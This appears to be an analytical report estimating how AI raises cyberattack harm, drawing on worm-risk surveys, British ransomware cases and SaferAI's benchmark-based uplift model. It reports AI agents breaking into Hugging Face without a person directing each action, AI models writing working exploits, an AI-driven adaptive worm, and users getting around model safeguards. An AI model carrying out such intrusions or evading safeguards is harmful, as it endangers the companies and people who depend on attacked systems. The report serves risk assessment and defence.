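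The survey's method of calculating totals probably contributed. Respondents gave a probability for each range of damage, and the researchers multiplied each probability by the damage and added the results. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Counting that range as $3 trillion adds nearly $3 billion, about a fifth of the $15 billion. Few people can tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. Respondents could correct the final figure, however, and the table shows the corrected figures.

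The proportional increase is probably more reliable than the dollar totals. Someone who overestimates the damage from a worm will do so in the scenarios both with and without better AI, so much of the error cancels out in the ratio.

### Which attackers would cause the added harm

Halstead and Righetti report substantial disagreement about this, especially in the AI scenario. The medians in the earlier table show the source of the disagreement. Suppose AI made the elite exploit a certainty for everyone from OC2 upwards and helped with nothing else. This assumption is simpler than the survey's, but it isolates the effect of removing one obstacle. The table gives the yearly chance of an attack from each tier before and after this change.

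| Tier | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC2, individual professionals | 0% → 7% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 7% |
| OC3, criminal groups | 0.1% → 1% | 0% → 3% | 11% → 45% |
| OC4, states such as North Korea | 1% → 4% | 8% → 31% | 12% → 17% |
| OC5, the most capable states | 3% → 3% | 32% → 34% | 5% → 5% |
| At least one attack | 4% → 14% | 38% → 56% | 26% → 60% |

With the authors' median estimates, individuals become the largest source of risk. With the experts' medians, nearly all of the risk still comes from states, and with the superforecasters' medians, criminal groups contribute the most. The risk from the top states barely changes in any column, because they can already build elite exploits.

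The figures for individuals depend on whether AI would also help with the rest of the worm. In these estimates, individual professionals have only an 8% chance of managing those steps. If AI made success at them certain too, the chance of an attack from this tier would rise from 7% to 85% a year, and individuals would cause most of the harm. Halstead and Righetti consider such help likely, because writing exploits and writing worms both draw on general coding ability. Several respondents also said that lone hackers are more likely than states to cause enormous damage by accident.

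### Modern defences and the patching delay

A copy of WannaCry would achieve much less today. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 computers infected by the worm, and security software now looks for suspicious behaviour, such as one machine suddenly contacting thousands of others. An attacker would probably need to combine three or four exploits to do what EternalBlue did alone. Halstead and Righetti therefore treat the worst cases for 2017 as close to the limit of what is feasible now. They admit that, without classified information, it is hard to judge how a new worm would fare against these defences.

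AI may strengthen defences further by finding flaws before a product goes on sale. This benefit would take perhaps 6 to 12 months, as new versions replace old ones. Users of existing software remain exposed to a flaw until they install the patch, and AI does less to speed up installation. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw that both it and NotPetya exploited, and NotPetya struck 105 days after the patch.

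Patching has become faster since then. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that it took around 100 days for half of users to patch. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, 80% of the servers had the patch within 10 days and over 92% within 23 days. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of widely used software now typically patch within two weeks to three months, though they found no comprehensive recent data.

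About 400 million computers were potentially vulnerable to EternalBlue before the patch. Patching 90% of them would still leave 40 million unpatched, more than the number locked in Lloyd's mildest scenario. A patch can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect better AI to raise the risk for the first two weeks to three months after its release, and consider the longer-term effect ambiguous. Most respondents expected safeguards or early access for defenders to reduce the risk, but they disagreed about how much.

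### Claude Mythos and adaptive worms

The survey closed before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. At the time of the survey, AI was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. When Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, the model produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws. In another test, it wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch. If attackers could work at that speed, even users who install a patch the day it comes out would be exposed for a few hours.

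None of the exploits that Halstead and Righetti reviewed met every part of their definition of an elite exploit. The closest gave complete control of computers running FreeBSD without any action by the user, but far fewer than 10 million systems run FreeBSD. Anthropic's own experts also produced the results with large computing budgets, and the results don't show what a moderately skilled hacker could do in three months. Anthropic limited Mythos to vetted organisations and gave the public Fable, a version with strong cyber safeguards.

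Halstead and Righetti hadn't studied the mid-2026 models in depth, but they find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable Mythos without safeguards would match the survey's scenario. The median expert had expected AI to reach that point in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (their study gives two dates for each). Halstead and Righetti now consider these forecasts conservative. If AI reached that point earlier, the added harm would begin sooner, but the estimate of its size would stay the same.

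Their model also leaves out worms that change their behaviour after release. Researchers at the University of Toronto have built one that uses AI models anyone can download, according to OODA Loop's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*. It runs the models on the computers it infects and looks for different weaknesses in each new target, so patching a single flaw wouldn't stop it. Such a worm might not need an elite exploit, in which case the estimates above miss a way for less skilled attackers to cause severe harm. The researchers have so far tested the prototype in an isolated virtual environment, Scientific American reports, which is weak evidence about how far it would spread through defended networks.

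## Severe incidents caused by attackers of modest skill

Like a worm, an attack on a single company can cause a billion-dollar loss if thousands of other companies depend on that company. Such an attack may not require an elite exploit, so people far less skilled than state attackers might manage it. Three recent British attacks, all by criminals, show how much skill this kind of damage takes.

### Transport for London, 2024

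Between 31 August and 3 September 2024, two teenagers, Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair, broke into the computers of Transport for London (TfL), the city's public transport operator. They got in easily. According to LBC's *TfL cyber-criminals behind 'Britain's biggest transport hack' jailed for 11 years*, they used stolen employee data and tricked the helpdesk into resetting a password. One worked from his parents' flat and the other from his grandmother's home, according to Geo News' *'Scattered Spider' hackers jailed for London transport cyberattack* (2026).

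The rest of the attack was much harder. Flowers and Jubair worked their way up to the highest level of access in TfL's network, and the judge in *R v Flowers and Jubair* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026) called the offence highly sophisticated. Jubair already had a conviction for hacking and blackmailing the chipmaker Nvidia. The pair had about as much money and manpower as an OC1 or OC2 operation but far more skill than their ages (17 and 18) suggest, so it would be a mistake to count this as a low-skill attack.

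The damage was also smaller than the publicity implied. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each* puts the cost of repairs at £29 million. The judge put it at about £25 million, excluding the cost of guarding against similar attacks. TfL says it also lost £10 million in income. Adding that to the higher repair figure gives £39 million, about a twentieth of the $1 billion that defines a severe attack. Prosecutors suggested that the damage could have reached £56 billion if the pair had shut down the transport network, but the judge called this highly speculative.

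### Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, 2025

In April 2025, criminals attacked two British retailers, Marks & Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op. The engineering institution IET attributes the attacks to Scattered Spider, a hacking collective that Flowers and Jubair also had links to. The attackers used tools from DragonForce, which supplies ransomware to other criminals, so they didn't have to write their own.

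Their skill in other respects is less clear. Prosecutors in the TfL case described Scattered Spider as more a pattern of behaviour than a defined group, so the skill of two people linked to it is weak evidence of how skilled the M&S attackers were.

The main loss estimate for the M&S and Co-op attacks comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a non-profit that the insurance industry set up to measure large cyber incidents. The CMC put their combined cost at £270 million to £440 million ($360 million to $587 million), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Sets Its Sights on US Expansion*. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* explains that the CMC counts the two attacks as one event because they came close together, used similar methods and were probably carried out by the same attacker.

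### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

Of the three attacks, only the one on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in August 2025 was severe. The CMC estimates that it cost the British economy £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The total includes lost business at JLR and its suppliers, and the cost of responding to the incident and rebuilding computer systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Wells (2025) notes that the cost could be higher if the attack seriously affected operational technology, the systems that control machinery.

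Four to six people at the CMC worked full time on the estimate for over a month, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US*. JLR couldn't comment, so the team used public data and spoke to companies in its supply chain. The published range is surprisingly narrow for an estimate made without the victim's help, but the true cost would be below $1 billion only if it were less than half of the lower bound.

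Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* leaves the attackers' skill unclear. It says only that the attack was linked to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loosely affiliated collective that could include both experts and beginners. The JLR attack is therefore good evidence of how damage spreads, but not of what low-skill attackers can do. None of the three cases involves both attackers of clearly modest skill and a loss of $1 billion.

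### Why some intrusions become so expensive

In October 2026, somebody impersonated a trusted contact to get the login details of an employee at the online retailer ASOS. The deception resembled the one at TfL, but it led to an unauthorised notification on some customers' phones, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). ASOS locked down the affected platforms immediately, which may explain the small effect, though the intruders may never have wanted to do more.

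Deceiving a helpdesk therefore takes very different skills from taking over a large network. TfL's attackers had both. Attackers who lack the second kind can rent tools that make up for some of it, as those who used DragonForce's tools did. Once attackers have stopped a company from working, the harm to everyone else depends mainly on who relies on that company.

According to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025), the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) targeted only that company but affected more than 5,000 organisations, including suppliers and dealers. The attackers didn't have to break into any of the others. A supplier with no other large customer loses its income when the carmaker stops ordering parts, however good its own security is.

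Christodoulos Patsalides, governor of the Central Bank of Cyprus, argues in Cyprus Mail's *CBC governor warns that cyberattacks threaten global financial stability* (2026) that an attack on a relatively small entity could set off a crisis across the financial system if it affected payments, access to deposits or the reliability of data. This is a warning rather than a finding, but the reasoning is sound for any small firm whose service many others can't quickly replace.

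Shared software and cloud services create the same kind of dependence. In *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk*, an article for the risk-modelling firm Moody's, Mican points to faulty software updates and an outage of about 14 hours at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025, none of which involved an attacker. If a mistake can interrupt thousands of businesses at once, an attacker who reaches the same system might not need exceptional skill to cause similar disruption, although reaching that system may be very hard.

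Slow recovery adds to the cost. JLR's British factories stopped for about five weeks, and The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reported that full recovery was not expected until January 2026. It also reported that JLR itself would bear over half of the £1.9 billion, or more than £950 million. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* cites analysts who put losses during the shutdown at around £50 million a week, or about £250 million over five weeks. The two estimates may count different things, but the gap suggests that much of JLR's cost came from the slow restart and repairs.

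Defenders can limit the damage by acting early, but this is disruptive too. TfL cut its own internet connection to force the hackers out, and the Co-op shut down parts of its own systems, according to ITPro's *Financial impact of cyber attacks on UK retailers laid bare*. Defenders may have very little time to make such decisions. In financially motivated intrusions in 2025, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to a second, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to figures from the security company CrowdStrike cited in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026).

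Poor preparation makes containment and recovery harder. In 2022, a ransomware campaign hit Costa Rica's government. The country's Comptroller General estimated that the response alone, across ten institutions, cost roughly 14 times what they had spent on cybersecurity the year before. According to Cyprus Mail's summary of a Digital Cooperation Organisation report, an audit had already identified the ministry that later failed, but the country lacked sufficient funding, an operational plan and an enforceable duty to report incidents. A better-prepared government could have suffered much less from the same attackers.

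### Schneier's argument about skill and restraint

If damage depends so much on the victim, attackers' restraint matters as well as their skill. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay, security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that AI will bring in attackers with less restraint. He observes that hacking required skill until experts began to share their tools, which "script kiddies" could use without understanding how they worked. AI goes much further because it can carry out an attack with little direction.

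Schneier next argues that long training instils a moral code along with skill, which is why murderous doctors are rare even though any doctor knows how to poison someone. People who get the ability to do harm from AI skip that training, so they don't pick up the moral code that comes with it. He doesn't expect AI companies' safeguards to keep the ability from them for long, because people can run other models on their own computers without any safeguards.

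Some evidence supports the first step. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without a person directing each action. But OpenAI is one of the world's leading AI developers, so the incident doesn't show what a beginner could do. Schneier also claims that smaller open models are already as good as the leading companies' models, but Halstead and Righetti still treat an open model with Mythos's capabilities as hypothetical.

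The second step is weaker for hacking than for medicine. Flowers and Jubair were highly skilled, but they hadn't spent years in a profession that expels people for misconduct. According to the CPS, Flowers acknowledged in a chat that locking a hospital's systems might kill an elderly patient on life support but threatened to do it anyway. He was already on bail over ransomware attacks on American companies. People have long been able to learn hacking without learning professional norms, so AI may remove less restraint than Schneier's comparison with doctors implies.

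Experienced criminals show some restraint, but often because they fear the consequences. Halstead and Righetti note that the ransomware group BlackMatter explicitly avoids certain sectors. Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, but it arrested members of DarkSide after the gang's 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused a diplomatic incident. A beginner with an AI system has less to lose than a gang with an established business, and may not know which targets would provoke a government.

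In GovAI's worm survey, the weakest tiers looked the most willing to cause destruction, but they have far more members. If willingness is spread evenly within each tier, Halstead and Righetti's medians imply a willingness of about 0.6% a year for each of the most capable states and 0.002% to 0.02% for each professional. So the survey isn't evidence that a typical low-skill hacker is less restrained than a typical state.

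The respondents' concern about accidents by lone hackers is more plausible, because it takes skill to predict where malicious software will spread and to stop it in time. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 took roughly two person-weeks to write. It infected about 50 million systems. But states make such mistakes too, as Russia did with NotPetya. Beginners are probably more careless, but there is too little evidence to say by how much.

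### How unusual these attacks are

The famous cases are a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of all attacks. The British survey that GovAI used implies that about 98,000 firms a year suffer a harmful outcome (1.43 million firms × 43% × 16%), while the CMC analysed only two major events in 2025, involving three firms. Mican says that most cyber events produce small insurance claims, and that attacks which spread through software to thousands of organisations are rare. Moody's sells models of such risks, so it has no obvious reason to play them down.

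Even Scattered Spider's attacks rarely cost nearly as much as the attack on JLR. American prosecutors allege that Jubair and other members carried out 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, and that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms, according to *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026). That averages about $1 million per intrusion, excluding repairs and lost business.

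These attackers also relied on experience that beginners don't have. Government Technology's *Two sentenced for TfL cyberattack* reports that Britain's National Crime Agency believes prosecuting Flowers and Jubair has effectively halted the group's criminal activity. If so, the group, which has been blamed for hundreds of attacks, probably depended on a few capable people. The retailers' attackers also needed DragonForce. These cases therefore don't show that being able to deceive a helpdesk is enough to shut down a carmaker.

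### A range of losses for each tier

Rare incidents can still account for much of the total harm. At the British survey's average of £8,260 each, the worst incidents at all 98,000 harmed firms cost about £810 million. JLR's own share of its loss was larger, so an estimate that applied the survey's average to every successful attack on a British firm would leave out a loss greater than all the others combined.

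The same could happen in the invented low tier described earlier, which has 10,000 successes and $100 million in losses a year. Suppose that for every 100,000 of those successes, one more attack stops a company like JLR and costs $2.5 billion. Such a loss would occur once every ten years on average and add $250 million a year to the tier's expected harm. At a rate of one in a million, it would add only $25 million a year. The typical loss would be almost the same in either case, and a survey of a few thousand firms would be too small to distinguish the two rates.

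Each tier therefore needs its own estimate of how likely every size of loss is. The estimate for low-skill attackers should treat thefts from individuals separately from intrusions into companies that many others depend on. The estimate for elite attackers should include failed sabotage and quiet spying as well as disasters. The chance that a low-skill intruder reaches a critical company and gains enough control to stop it from working is the hardest to estimate. The British cases show that the resulting loss can exceed $1 billion, but there are too few cases, and the attackers' skill is too uncertain, to estimate how often that would happen.

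## How AI changes the number, success and cost of attacks

Past losses come mostly from attacks made without much help from AI. To estimate what AI adds, researchers have to work out how it changes each factor in the sum. Halstead and Righetti note that few published risk models explain how AI's cyber capabilities cause harm. SaferAI's December 2025 study covers an unusually wide range of attacks. In it, Murray and colleagues define nine scenarios by attacker, target and method, and estimate how the best AI systems of late 2025 would change the harm from each.

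| Scenario | Target | Method | Expected harm with AI | Chance of success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 phishing | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Change the payment details on a real invoice | Rises most | Rises |
| OC2 data breach | Clinics, law firms, schools | Buy stolen passwords, copy data, threaten to publish it | Rises | Does not rise |
| OC2 access broker | Firms with 50–250 employees | Steal passwords by phishing and sell them to other criminals | Rises | Rises |
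| OC3 denial of service | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Flood a service with traffic until it fails | Rises | Rises |
| OC3 ransomware, small firm | Revenue of $10–50 million | Break in through a software flaw, steal and lock data | Rises | Rises |
| OC3 ransomware, large firm | Revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | As above | Falls | Rises |
| OC4 sabotage, small utility | About 500,000 electricity customers | Cross from office computers to control systems and cut power | Rises | Rises |
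| OC4 sabotage, large utility | 7–9 million electricity customers | As above | Rises | Rises |
| OC5 espionage | A large defence contractor | Steal designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself | Falls | Does not rise |

The study presents most of these results as charts. It gives a full set of numbers for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, which illustrates how the method works.

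### The baseline for one scenario

The attackers are criminal groups of about ten people. Murray and colleagues start from roughly 700 ransomware affiliates, criminals who rent ransomware from its makers and carry out the attacks themselves. They assume that about 200 of these are groups of that size. Of those 200, they assume that 40% attack firms of this size, 40% of those both steal and lock data, and 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves nine groups, which they round up to 10.

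The estimate of 200 attempted attacks per group per year draws on three others: 150 based on working time, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the steady income a team needs to stay together. The first was given the most weight.

The chance of success comes from a public catalogue of attackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK, which lists 14 tactics, such as getting in or moving from one machine to another. The researchers keep only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack. They treat finding a victim and gathering tools as certain, because an attack can't start without them. The other nine are getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, exploring the network, spreading through it, collecting data, keeping contact with the hijacked machines, sending the data out and locking the originals:

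0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 6.4%

Each number is the chance that a step works if the one before it has worked, so the method doesn't require the steps to be independent. A successful attack costs $815,000 on average, made up of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 in ransom (30% of victims pay, at an average of $550,000). The baseline is therefore:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year

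Murray and colleagues round the damage to $0.8 million and get $102 million. As a check, they calculate that each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 affiliates earned at the same rate, victims worldwide would pay about $600 million a year, not far from an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. The check is useful for ransoms but doesn't cover recovery costs, which make up 80% of the damage.

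The scenario also covers only 10 of about 700 affiliates, so $104 million is a small part of the harm from ransomware, and adding up all nine scenarios would not give a total for cybercrime.

### From benchmark scores to uplift

Murray and colleagues measure AI capability with two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty. They then asked experts to imagine attackers with an AI system that could solve a particular task and every easier one, and to estimate how many groups would attack, how often, and how likely each step of an attack would be to succeed.

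The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and revised them. Each expert had to produce 50 such estimates, covering five benchmark tasks for each of ten factors, a process that takes weeks or months.

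That is why the human experts estimated only one scenario, small-firm ransomware. For the rest, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. They also had it estimate the human experts' scenario so that they could compare the two sets of answers. One human expert then checked all the model's estimates for implausible values.

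The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation, which turns many uncertain estimates into a range of totals. In each of 100,000 runs, the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for expected harm. Taking all the values in a run from one expert keeps related estimates together, since someone who expects many new attackers may also expect them to succeed more often.

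The table shows the language model's estimates for ransomware against small firms. "Saturating AI" means a system that can solve every task in both benchmarks. Each cell gives the most likely value, with a 90% range in brackets where the study reports one.

| Factor | Baseline | AI of late 2025 | Saturating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
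| Getting in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Running code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Spreading through the network | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Locking the data | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% (15–50%) | 34% (12–63%) | 30% (12–62%) |
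| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 ($192,000–$1.14 million) | $625,000 ($223,000–$1.28 million) |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 ($300,000–$1.5 million) | $703,000 ($279,000–$1.84 million) | $761,000 ($381,000–$1.53 million) |

The study defines volume uplift as:

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

The most likely values give 12 × 215 ÷ (10 × 200), or about 1.3, for the AI of late 2025, and about 2.2 for saturating AI. Efficacy uplift is the same kind of ratio for the chance of success. If the four steps missing from the table stay at their baseline values, the chance of success rises from 6.4% to about 10% with the AI of late 2025 and about 13% with saturating AI, so efficacy uplift is 1.6 and 2.1 respectively. Damage per success grows by a factor of only 1.1 with the AI of late 2025 and 1.2 with saturating AI.

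Multiplying the three ratios gives a total uplift of about 2.4 for the AI of late 2025, which would raise expected harm from $104 million to about $250 million. For saturating AI, the uplift is about 5.3 and expected harm would reach about $550 million. These figures are rough because the study calculates uplift from the means of its simulated distributions, and the largest estimates can pull those means upwards.

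The simulated totals range much more widely. The 90% range is $9 million to $1.7 billion a year for the AI of late 2025, and $30 million to $2.9 billion for saturating AI. The most common simulated total for the AI of late 2025, $103 million, isn't comparable to the $102 million baseline, so their closeness doesn't mean that AI added nothing. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a much higher mean.

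### What the experts disagreed about

The human experts' discussion shows why their estimates for the same scenario varied so much. When discussing the number of attackers, some argued that technical skill isn't the main barrier. LockBit, once the most active ransomware service, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if they recognise the group's name. Others thought that newcomers could operate independently using old ransomware code that anyone can download, especially in countries with weak law enforcement.

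AI could save existing groups a lot of time, because finding flaws and writing exploits are among their slowest tasks. In the baseline, half of all attempts fail after one person-day, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter take ten and may succeed. The average is 4.25 person-days, so six people could make at least six attempts a week. Murray and colleagues halved that to three, because a small group would struggle to manage so many attacks at once. If coordination is the limit, faster exploit writing will add few attempts. Some experts also doubted that groups would want to attack more often, since this could attract attention.

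Another way to study this question is to measure directly the resources attackers use. In their paper on the general method, Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) that looks for bottlenecks, defined as steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and then estimates how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. If a step that took 10% of the total no longer needed any resources, attackers could run 11% more attacks with the same resources, or twice as many if the step had taken half.

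The experts expected AI to help weaker groups succeed more than stronger ones, which already have the skills. But if a few strong groups make most of the attempts, even large improvements among the rest will barely change the overall success rate. One participant said that the top eight brokers account for 80% of all the stolen network access on offer, and thought that affiliates were probably similarly concentrated.

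There is also no obvious way for AI to increase the damage an attack does. Ransomware groups already set their demands according to what a firm can afford, and asking for more could bankrupt it. Attackers who control a small firm's network can usually reach most of what matters, which limits how much AI could add to recovery costs. The main counterargument is that AI could help criminals find crueller forms of pressure, such as threatening a hospital's patients.

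### Results across the nine scenarios

The AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. None of the four factors was the main cause in every scenario. Because the factors multiply, Murray and colleagues measure each one's contribution by the logarithm of its growth, so a fourfold rise counts twice as much as a twofold rise. On the most likely values above, the chance of success accounts for more than half of the uplift in small-firm ransomware, and the number of groups for about a fifth. The order differed in other scenarios, but attempts per attacker never contributed most. The language model's explanations for this include the risk of detection by police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

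In the model, AI increased the number of attacks most for OC1 phishing and OC2 data breaches. Phishing also had the largest modelled total uplift from late-2025 AI, because of personalised emails and faster research on victims.

The study's conclusion that AI doesn't consistently favour low-level or high-level attackers should be treated with some caution. The weakest attackers gained the most and the strongest appeared to lose, but there is only one scenario at each end of the scale, and attackers in the middle don't fit the pattern. The scenarios also differ in target and method, and nine are too few to separate the effect of an attacker's skill from that of the kind of attack.

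### Why espionage appeared to decline

In the espionage scenario, the AI of late 2025 reduced all four factors, including the number of attacks. According to Murray and colleagues, the language model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder a top-level state's hackers and might mislead them. The predicted effect was small because such hackers are skilled enough to limit it, but small reductions compound. If each of the four factors falls by 10%, expected harm falls by 34%.

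The second reason is statistical. The baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, and the model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the study calculates the mean as:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline has a most likely value of 10 and limits of 1 and 60, which gives a mean of 16.8. If an estimator keeps the most likely value at 10 but narrows the limits to 5 and 15, the mean drops to 10, so the factor falls by about 40%.

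The same two problems reduced expected harm in the scenario of ransomware against large firms, where the model's uncertainty about AI's effect was over the size of the ransom. Neither result is good evidence that AI makes attackers less dangerous. A state that found AI unhelpful could stop using it, so the espionage result is better interpreted as showing little or no uplift.

### Whether attackers move to larger targets

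Target uplift has no simple formula, so Murray and colleagues look for it by comparing similar attacks on small and large victims. If AI helped ransomware groups move to larger victims, attacks on large firms should grow faster than attacks on small ones. Instead, the number of groups attacking small firms rose with AI, while the number attacking large firms barely changed. Successful attacks also rose steeply against small firms and only modestly against large ones.

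The results for the two sabotage scenarios are less clear. As AI improved, attackers increasingly targeted large utilities over small ones, especially between the AI of late 2025 and saturating AI. Yet successful attacks on large utilities grew less than those on small ones. AI may therefore lead attackers to try harder targets before it does much to help them succeed. This matters for severe attacks because an attack in the large-utility scenario cuts power to about a million customers and causes billions of dollars in losses.

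Both comparisons keep the attacker's level fixed. Murray and colleagues left out combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also explain that if unskilled hackers never attack uranium plants today, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, so no ratio can describe the change. The study therefore can't show whether AI will enable low-skill attackers to carry out severe attacks, the change that could most alter the balance between the tiers.

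### How reliable the estimates are

The comparison between human and simulated experts is the best test of the study, and the results are mixed. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, three that are each half of the human estimate give a total that is an eighth of it. The human experts' estimates of total uplift were much larger than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large.

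For the AI of late 2025, the humans' estimates assumed an AI that could solve a Cybench task that took the fastest human team 11 minutes, while the model's estimates assumed an AI that could solve one that took 43 minutes. So this gap isn't due to the humans imagining a better puzzle solver.

The humans weren't necessarily closer to the truth. Their mean lay above the middle half of the simulated results, so a minority of very high estimates had a large effect on it, as in surveys of cybercrime victims. One expert's figure was a third of the baseline, which the expert apparently hadn't taken into account. The model was also inconsistent. It sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable AI, as with running code and ransom payments in the table above, even though its instructions said the better system could do everything the weaker one could.

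Murray and colleagues think their results can still help rank risks, although they advise against relying on the exact numbers. Even the ranking is doubtful if the model underestimates some kinds of attack more than others. Nobody can tell whether it does, because there are human estimates for only one scenario.

Another weakness is that neither benchmark measures social engineering, the skill of deceiving people. Phishing, the scenario with the largest uplift, depends heavily on that skill. The researchers also linked ransom negotiation to Cybench, partly because Cybench includes cryptography puzzles, and several of the human experts found it hard to generalise from the benchmark to negotiation.

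The level the study assigns to the AI of late 2025 is also imprecise. On BountyBench, the best system with published results had found 5 of 47 flaws, with up to three attempts at each. Those five ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, which adds up to 113. Because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, the researchers treated the system as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, although it had found only two of them. They also warn that newer systems, which had no published scores yet, would probably have done better.

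AI has improved a lot since then. The language model's low estimate for the large-utility scenario was based on the view that AI couldn't yet help much with sophisticated exploits, though saturating AI was expected to. Only months later, Mythos was writing working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. The estimates for saturating AI are therefore probably a better guide to what attackers could do with a system like Mythos. They are less useful for steps such as negotiating a ransom, which depend little on writing exploits.

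The study also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by citing reports that people can still get around the safeguards on leading models, and they suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. In the small-firm ransomware scenario, the AI of late 2025 adds roughly $140 million a year, using the most likely values. If only a quarter of that uplift reached attackers, it would add about $35 million.

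The simulation also omits two effects that work in opposite directions. A group whose success rate doubled would collect over $4 million a year in ransoms, which could attract new attackers. Defenders' responses could lower the chance of success, but Murray and colleagues left them out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders will.

Controlled experiments that compare attackers' success with and without AI would avoid much of this guesswork. Murray and colleagues would prefer such evidence, but they point out that experiments are expensive and can test only existing AI systems, and that nobody could run a realistic trial with a top-level state's spies.

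## Comparing the two totals

An AI system that could help someone build a worm would probably help ordinary criminals too, so developers need to know which kind of added harm is larger. Lukosiute et al. and Halstead and Righetti both give their results in dollars a year, so the two can be roughly compared.

### The published figures on one scale

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, as surveys and market data suggest, a 20% rise would add $100 billion. The worm model implies that AI would add $1 billion to $10 billion, the same as a 0.2% to 2% rise in cybercrime.

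On these figures, mass attacks look 10 to 100 times worse, but the 20% rise is hypothetical. Lukosiute and colleagues use it to show how small an increase would add $100 billion, an amount that some AI companies have treated as catastrophic. They leave AI's actual effect to future research and accept that AI could even reduce cybercrime if it helps defenders more than criminals.

The worm estimate is hypothetical too, because it assumes that AI has already made elite exploits available to many professional hackers. If the chance of this were 50%, the expected addition would be half as large. The model also covers only one kind of severe attack, while the $500 billion covers nearly all cybercrime.

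SaferAI's model of ransomware against small firms provides some evidence about whether a 20% rise is realistic. In the model, the AI of late 2025 raises expected harm from these attacks by about 140%. If crimes that AI helps this much made up a seventh of all cybercrime, and the rest stayed the same, the total would rise by 20%. A 2% rise would require only a seventieth. But the 140% figure is based on a language model's estimates for a crime that the researchers expected AI to help with, so it is weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole.

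Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, and nobody knows how much of that rise AI caused. If AI caused a tenth of it and the same was true worldwide, AI added about $13 billion in losses that year, which is more than the top of the worm model's range. A 2% rise due to AI is therefore easy to believe, while a 20% rise is possible but has little evidence behind it yet.

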